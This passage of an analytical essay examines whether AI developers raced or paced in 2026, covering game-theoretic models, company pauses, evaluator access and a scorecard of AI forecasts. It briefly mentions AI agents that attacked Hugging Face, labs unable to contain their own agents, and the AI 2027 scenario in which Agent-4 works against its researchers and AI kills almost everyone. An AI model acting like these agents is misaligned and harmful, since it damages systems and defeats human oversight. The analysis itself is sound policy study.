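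The leader also does better by racing than by pacing if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because pacing would mean a long wait in danger before safety caught up. On this model, Amodei's claim that AI could outpace safety within a year is an argument for acting before pacing stops being in the leader's interest.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The model described so far assumes that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. In reality, a developer uses its newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about them late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A company that breaks a tacit agreement to pace can then race unnoticed for the length of the lag. By the time its rival sees the new model and starts racing too, the first company has a lead that the rival cannot close.

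In the middle range, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the invented numbers above, the longest lag that sustains pacing is about six months if the danger is 11% a year, about 13 months at 12%, and about seven years at 18%. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is.

Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten this lag, which is why Fudenberg and Koh mention METR. Amodei's first step therefore matters more than its modest requirements suggest, but it can only make pacing possible. Both companies racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, so two companies that know everything about each other may still race.

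The White House accord is less useful for this purpose. Its outside auditors check whether a company's controls work, and the company does not have to publish the results. A rival would learn little about how capable the company's internal models are.

Musk's suggestion could even make pacing harder. If developers continue research and only delay releases, the gap between what they have and what others can see grows. A public delay then looks like restraint, though the company may be building a lead. Internal models can also do harm before anyone sells access to them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, internal models create no danger until deployment.

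### One careful company among three

Gan is much less hopeful about voluntary action. Under the accord, each company still chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, so it gains as much as before from speeding up. In the calibrated model, the probability of catastrophe stays at 75%.

The accord could still reduce the risk if it led companies to do more safety research. Gan calculates that if all three raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, even though they would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75%, the most then available. With the same share for safety and a common rule on capability research, it would fall to about 4%. These figures bound what audits could achieve by increasing safety research, but the model does not measure how well the audits themselves work.

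He also calculates what one company can achieve by holding back while the other two respond as they like:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one company restrained | Catastrophe, all restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

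In the first row, one company almost stops capability research. This cuts the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, while a rule for all three companies would cut it by 69. That company would also lose most of its chance of winning the market.

The rivals' response depends on the assumed size of the prize for commercial leadership. With three companies, if one holds back slightly, the others slow down when the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up when it is less than that. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, so the rivals don't change pace if the restraint is small and slow down only if it is larger, as in the table.

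Gan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* disagree most about what happens when the industry is very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough danger rules out permanent racing, while Gan's companies race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. The results differ partly because the models assume different sources of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable company, so a leader that slows to the threshold removes the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing down achieves less in Gan's model, where each company's research endangers everyone and the leader's restraint doesn't remove the danger from its rivals.

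The other reason is that companies in Gan's model cannot punish a rival that breaks an agreement. He concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat that everyone will return to racing can sustain such a pledge. Which conclusion fits the AI industry depends largely on whether companies can detect cheating quickly. Faster safety progress also makes companies race harder in Gan's model, but it makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's, because keeping level with the threshold then requires giving up less growth.

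Real developers differ from both models in ways that favour racing. At least five American companies and several Chinese ones would have to trust one another to hold back, and each additional company is one more that might cheat. Amodei wanted export controls on chips to keep Chinese developers behind, so that American developers could slow down without losing their lead.

### Releases kept coming

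Judging by their releases, developers did not slow down that autumn. Google released four models in seven weeks, although Hassabis had backed pacing, and Meta and Anthropic also released new models.

However, release dates are a poor guide to the pace of development. A model released in October has usually finished most of its training some time earlier, so these releases may largely reflect decisions made before Amodei's essay. A company can also train at full speed while releasing nothing. Outsiders can see releases, prices and test scores, but not how many chips a company is using to train its next model.

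The companies' disclosures about training suggest a few real but limited delays. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Just before its developer conference that month, it also dropped plans to release Astra's successor after the model did worse on safety tests, according to Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal. People outside OpenAI don't know how long the pause lasted or how many chips it left idle, so they can't judge how much it hurt the company competitively.

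In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model to January and paused general releases. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that the company had pushed back the full internal use of a frontier model. Delaying internal use is a better sign of pacing than delaying a release, because internal use speeds up the building of the next model. The company also said it would extend the training delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January.

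Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is the easiest measure to compare with what Amodei had asked for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the wait far too short. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei recommended for the industry, come to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's own estimate, Anthropic's wait provides only a small part of the time the world needs. Amodei described it as an experiment that the company may lengthen.

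AI was still speeding up its own development in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters. Anthropic could have given up that extra speed if it wanted to, but the finding does not show whether the company slowed down after September. By October it had also greatly enlarged its lease of compute from SpaceX. It could use those chips to serve customers while slowing its research, but it could also use them to speed up its research at any time.

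### Opening the companies to evaluators

The developers made more progress on the first step of Amodei's plan. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei had wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main findings without company edits. Mowshowitz praised the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI but wrote that neither had given the full employee-like access it had offered, partly because both wanted to protect trade secrets.

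The gap matters because a rival would most like to know a company's trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see how a company trains its models may be able to confirm that its safety procedures work, but not to tell anyone how fast its AI development is progressing.

OpenAI proposed another way to measure progress. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross common capability limits until they could understand and monitor their models better (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own models' scores on a fixed sample of its internal code. On the logarithmic version of the measure, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expected new capabilities to appear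 at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which ones, and he did not propose this range as the limit.

Publishing the figures was a small concession because it gave competitors useful information, but outsiders cannot check them because the code is private. Pachocki also accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable.

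### Alarm, advantage or a cartel

Several things suggest that the alarm was sincere. Anthropic had interrupted training and product work before Amodei published his essay, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. The employees who signed the July letter earn their living from the technology they wanted to slow down. Amodei also named events that had changed his mind, and one of them, the attack on Hugging Face, is publicly documented.

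The commercial explanation rests mainly on timing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale when Amodei published his essay, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. A company preparing to sell shares may want to look responsible, and a slowdown for everyone protects whichever company is ahead, which by November was Anthropic. Its releases also stopped only after Fable 5.2 had reached first place, when a pause disadvantaged it least.

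The delays do not seem to have frightened investors. Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the November essay but stood at $101.10, up about 10%, on the day it appeared. Other news could explain the rise. If investors did welcome the delays, Anthropic lost less from them than Amodei's word "costly" suggests. The company also benefited directly, because staff freed by the delay helped find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

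A desire to protect a lead cannot explain why Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, since SpaceXAI was behind and OpenAI had no secure lead. A slowdown could still have helped them if it gave them time to catch up. But if a theory can explain the leader's support by its lead and the others' support by their lack of one, no company's statement could have contradicted it.

Critics outside the companies suspect a cartel. A cartel limits what its members produce to raise their profits, and an agreement to slow down would, in a sense, limit production. The critics also warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already at the frontier, an objection that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also notes. Gan observes that the regular meetings under the accord may raise antitrust concerns, though its commitments concern safety controls and not speed. He would treat standards for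 safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

A safety agreement can resemble a cartel. Gan's common rule sets the research share that would maximise the three companies' joint payoff, which is what a cartel would choose, and it cuts the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The companies' interests align with the public's here because a catastrophe would destroy the companies too. But the model has no prices or customers, so it leaves out what the public would lose by waiting longer for better models or having fewer developers to choose from.

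Amodei's proposals only partly match what a cartel would want. In November he asked for a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders could test models and block their training or release. He opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further, and he wanted companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the rules, as Mowshowitz recounts. Established companies that wanted protection would usually ask for one weak national rule and a shield against lawsuits. But a large company can afford tests and licences more easily than a new one.

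### Restraint on condition that others join

The companies' conduct best fits a simpler explanation, that each would accept a substantial slowdown only if its rivals did too. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own but asks for 60 to 90 from everyone. OpenAI published its perplexity figures on its own but proposed that the limits apply to all developers together. On 30 November Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

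A structural account predicts this pattern, since companies in the middle range described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would act this way while they were unsure of one another. The prediction still depends on what the leaders believe, because a company is in that range only if its leaders think the danger is high enough. In 2023, Amodei faced many of the same rivals and saw no point in slowing down. He attributes his change of view to the evidence of danger, though the companies' revenue and the speed of their research had also grown enormously.

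Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause did not depend on anyone else joining in, so conditional restraint does not explain everything the two companies did. But six weeks is a short delay, it is unclear how much OpenAI lost by pausing, and each company had security problems of its own to fix. The two decisions are therefore only modest evidence that leading developers will give up some speed on their own. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI in particular, and another incident could have harmed it more than a pause.

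The two companies also disagree about who should decide. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves, and its essay does not specify who would verify them or what would happen to a developer that broke them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic wants a law. As long as Congress was unlikely to pass one, a company could support strict legislation at little risk. That may have changed in November, when the Democrats won both houses. Do Rosario expects them to try again to set safety rules, although Trump opposes broad restrictions. If they introduce a bill that limits the speed of development, each company will have to decide whether to support it when it might become law.

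## Forecasts of developers' behaviour made in advance

An explanation written after the event can be made to fit almost any outcome, as the release of R1 showed. Advance forecasts test a structural account better, because the forecaster has to specify the options and payoffs before knowing what the developer will choose. For example, a forecaster writing in 2025 would have had to weigh Anthropic's reasons for selling a model like Claude Mythos Preview against those for withholding it, and commit to one outcome.

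The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the AI industry, ends with predictions for the following year. Its record gives an idea of how hard it is to forecast developers' behaviour. Of the 69 predictions the report has graded on its *Predictions* page, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

So many people publish predictions about AI that some are likely to come true by chance, and readers remember the correct ones. A forecaster can also be right about what a company will do but wrong about why.

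### How AI 2027 gets from chips to behaviour

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the behaviour of AI developers in a story told mostly month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project. The authors wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and started again many times until they found the whole story plausible. They call the leading American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies.

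The story draws on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a forecast of how AI compute would be distributed. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He expected the leading company's share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20%, which would give that company about 40 times as much compute. China would keep 12 or 13% of the total but devote nearly all of its compute to frontier AI.

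Some of these figures are forecasts of companies' decisions. Google's share in 2027, for example, depends on its leaders using 90% of their AI chips to develop AGI, up from about 30%. Dean also expected the leading company to shift compute from serving customers to research experiments. He estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about a third of its compute to serve customers and 4% for research experiments. By late 2027, he expected the leader to use 13% for customers and 35% for experiments.

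Kokotajlo and colleagues derive most of the behaviour in their story from this division of chips and from rivalry:

1. In late 2025 OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, because they help it build the next model before its rivals do.
2. By mid-2026 it has improved its security, since a thief with its model could do research nearly 50% faster. But its security staff mostly cannot adopt measures that would slow research.
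3. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent, because China has too little compute to divide among competitors.
4. In late 2026 the Pentagon begins to contract OpenBrain directly.
5. In January 2027 OpenBrain keeps its newest model, Agent-2, to itself. It cites the danger, but mainly wants to use the model for research.
6. In July 2027 the trailing American companies call for rules to slow OpenBrain, because they can no longer compete.

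### Two endings from the same position

Individuals matter much more at the story's turning point. In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, while DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

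In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and researchers build a safer model. The chips, rivals and evidence are the same until the vote, so the outcome depends on how two members vote. In Latsis's terms, the committee is in a multiple-exit situation.

Other events depend on individuals. China's leader commits to AI only after overcoming his suspicion of software companies, and the American president decides not to nationalise OpenBrain after technology industry advisers argue against it. Other people in these positions might have chosen differently, even with the same chips and rivals.

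### Two earlier forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the US government to launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His main structural argument was that algorithms and model weights would become the most valuable secrets in AI. He concluded that a country with most of the chips could gain a lasting advantage by protecting its laboratories' secrets, and that open models would fall behind.

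*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It counts his prediction that open models would fade as wrong because the best were only three to six months behind the closed ones. A commenter replied that this was still a long way behind and that investors clearly thought closed models had an advantage. The scorecard's author partly accepted this, but argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage if anyone can download a similar model months later.

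Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario to AI 2027 four years earlier, called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting four things more than a year before ChatGPT:

- models that reason step by step in words
- better results from using more computation per answer
- training runs costing $100 million
- sweeping export controls on AI chips

Only the export controls are a decision by a government or company. The authors admit that the scenario also got many things wrong, and a hit rate cannot be calculated from a forecaster's own list of successes. One of the scenario's themes was AI propaganda, which, according to the blog Second Thoughts, an AI 2027 author has acknowledged "hasn't been as effective as feared".

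### Twelve claims and what happened

The tables below score twelve claims from the three forecasts against events up to December 2026. Six of the claims are about quantities, including model capability and the gaps between companies.

| Forecast | Claim about a quantity | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, end of 2025 | The leader earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion | Right |
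| AI 2027, end of 2025 | "OpenBrain valuation reaches $1T" | Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 | Wrong |
| AI 2027, late 2025 | The leader has 2.5 million H100e and 2 gigawatts | OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e and 1.9 gigawatts | Partly right |
| AI 2027, late 2025 | Other companies are "3–9 months behind" | The top American companies were within two months of each other | Wrong |
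| AI 2027, mid-2026 | DeepCent is "about six months behind" | The gap was about four months on one index | Right |
| *Situational Awareness* | Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | Investment ran ahead of the projection | Right |

The other six concern decisions by companies or governments.

| Forecast | Claim about a decision | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, late 2025 | The leader "focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research" | Anthropic and OpenAI both used AI heavily to build new models | Right |
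| AI 2027, mid-2026 | The leader can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | The authors judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached this level | Wrong |
| AI 2027, mid-2026 | China starts "the nationalization of Chinese AI research" | Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek continued as separate companies | Wrong |
| AI 2027, late 2026 | The Pentagon "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly" | Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement by July 2025, which led to a public fight | Partly right |
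| *Situational Awareness* | Open models fade | Moonshot, Meta and OpenAI published new weights | Wrong |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | "sweeping AI chip export controls" | The United States imposed them in October 2022 | Right |

If a partly right claim counts as half, the forecasters scored 3.5 out of 6 on quantities and 2.5 out of 6 on decisions. This difference is far too small to show that quantities are easier to predict. If every claim independently had an even chance of being right, two sets of six would still have different numbers of correct claims about 77% of the time.

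The scores also depend on which claims are chosen. AI 2027 also predicted that AI would reach 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. Replacing the revenue claim with this one would make the two scores equal. The open-models claim is partly about how good those models would be, so it could go in either table.

Forecasts of decisions are scored more strictly than forecasts of compute, because a compute forecast can be 10% or 50% too high, while a forecast that China will merge its AI research is either right or wrong. The story's figure of 2.5 million H100e lies outside Epoch's range for OpenAI, but 2 gigawatts was almost exactly right. Dean's table implies about 1.6 million H100e for that period, which is closer. He also expected the leading company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3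 billion, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Company totals may be easier to forecast than single decisions because they add up thousands of choices by customers, investors and suppliers, so one unusual choice usually changes the total very little. But many forecasters also got quantities wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

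### Right and wrong for different reasons

A wrong forecast can still be consistent with the structural account. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the fictional company OpenBrain to improve its security by mid-2026 despite the race. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that the real companies had not done so, because they could not yet reliably contain their own AI agents. The update adds that the companies might do better if judged only on protecting model weights. If competition led the companies to neglect security, it influenced them more than the forecasters expected.

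The missed forecast about China is worse for the structural account, because the story presented the merger as a direct result of China's shortage of chips. The shortage persisted, but the government left several developers competing. This suggests that knowing how much compute a country has is not enough to predict how its government will organise that compute.

AI 2027 correctly anticipated that the military would want frontier AI, but in the story the leading company cooperates with the government. Nothing in it resembles Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The government in the story considers using the Defense Production Act to give other companies' data centres to the leader, whereas Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

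OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 is not due until January 2027, so it does not appear in the tables. Anthropic also withheld a model when it restricted Mythos Preview nine months earlier, but this gives little support to the story's explanation. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and shared the model with outside organisations, whereas OpenBrain keeps knowledge of Agent-2's abilities within a small circle and uses the model for its own research.

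The story's call for rules in July 2027 is a more specific structural prediction, because the trailing companies want to slow the leader and the leader resists. Events so far suggest the opposite, since Anthropic and OpenAI, both among the leading companies, were among the first to call for a slowdown in September 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which a common rule can benefit any company under pressure to race, fits this better. Anyone making a structural forecast therefore has to choose between models that make different predictions about who will support regulation.

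### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. It averaged across categories such as compute, revenue and capability to keep compute from dominating the result, since 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

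Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. On the measure most central to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, the actual gain was only 17% of the predicted gain. A reply, apparently from one of the forecasters, pointed out that frontier developers' revenue had since overtaken the forecast.

By August, the authors put the pace at 70 to 90%. They listed the Chinese merger and the security claim as wrong predictions. They considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because a survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase.

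The research speed-up then went from the weakest part of the forecast to one of the strongest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's November estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing to calculate that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. These changes in pace did not make the forecasts about China or the Pentagon any more accurate, so a scenario can be nearly right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about the decisions people make.

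### Does the story assume the race?

Critics object that scenarios like AI 2027 assume from the start that developers will race. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's timeline, argued that commercial success might matter more to developers than the race to AGI, since OpenAI had talked more about consumer revenue. A company that mainly wants customers would use its chips to serve them and would have less reason to keep its best model for research. Much of the developers' later behaviour in the scenario would then not follow.

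In 2026, developers both served customers and used their models for research. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously, and it used Claude to speed up its own research. Contrary to the objection, a company can therefore pursue both aims, at least while it can keep buying more compute. The objection may become stronger if compute runs short and a company has to choose between them.

In a related objection, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that many competing systems seemed more likely than one dominant project, because models kept overtaking one another. Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale and that winner-take-all dynamics would intensify once AI began to improve itself rapidly. He said small companies would struggle to compete with giant data centres, and added that the group's war games usually include a handful of close followers as well as a leader.

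So far Dean and Kokotajlo have each been partly right. Compute has become more concentrated, as Kokotajlo's reply would suggest. Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and Epoch estimated 15 to 20% for the end of 2025. But no American company has pulled clearly ahead in model quality. Kokotajlo's prediction concerns a later stage, so the record to December 2026 cannot settle the disagreement.

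The authors' broader defence is that they did not aim for any particular ending and that a detailed story is useful even if it is unlikely to come true exactly. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that vaguer claims are more likely to be true but that specific ones are valuable for working through what might happen. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%, although someone who scored the steps separately would expect eight to happen.

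The title caused a similar problem. *Comments on "AI 2027"* objected that the authors' median dates for an AI that could outperform the best programmers were later than the title suggested: 2028, 2030 and 2033. The critic feared that the warning would seem to have failed just before people needed it. The authors had chosen 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year. That year can come well before the median if a forecaster gives some probability to much later dates.

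In August 2026 the forecasters changed what their dates meant, having realised that they had never agreed whether the dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that from then on, the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November update likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

This makes the dates easier to interpret, but it leaves out the decision that matters most for a structural account, which is whether to slow down. If Anthropic extends its training delay beyond January 2027 and AI progress slows, the new forecasts will not have failed, because their condition will not have been met. To test whether competition forces companies to race, forecasters would need to publish a separate probability that each developer will slow down, along with what they expect its rivals to do.

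AI Futures Project members also have a reason to hope that developers do not race. Since July 2026 they have published proposals for pacing AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. A forecast meant as a warning can prevent the behaviour it describes. If such a warning persuades leaders to slow down, their beliefs will have changed their decision while their chips and rivals stayed the same.
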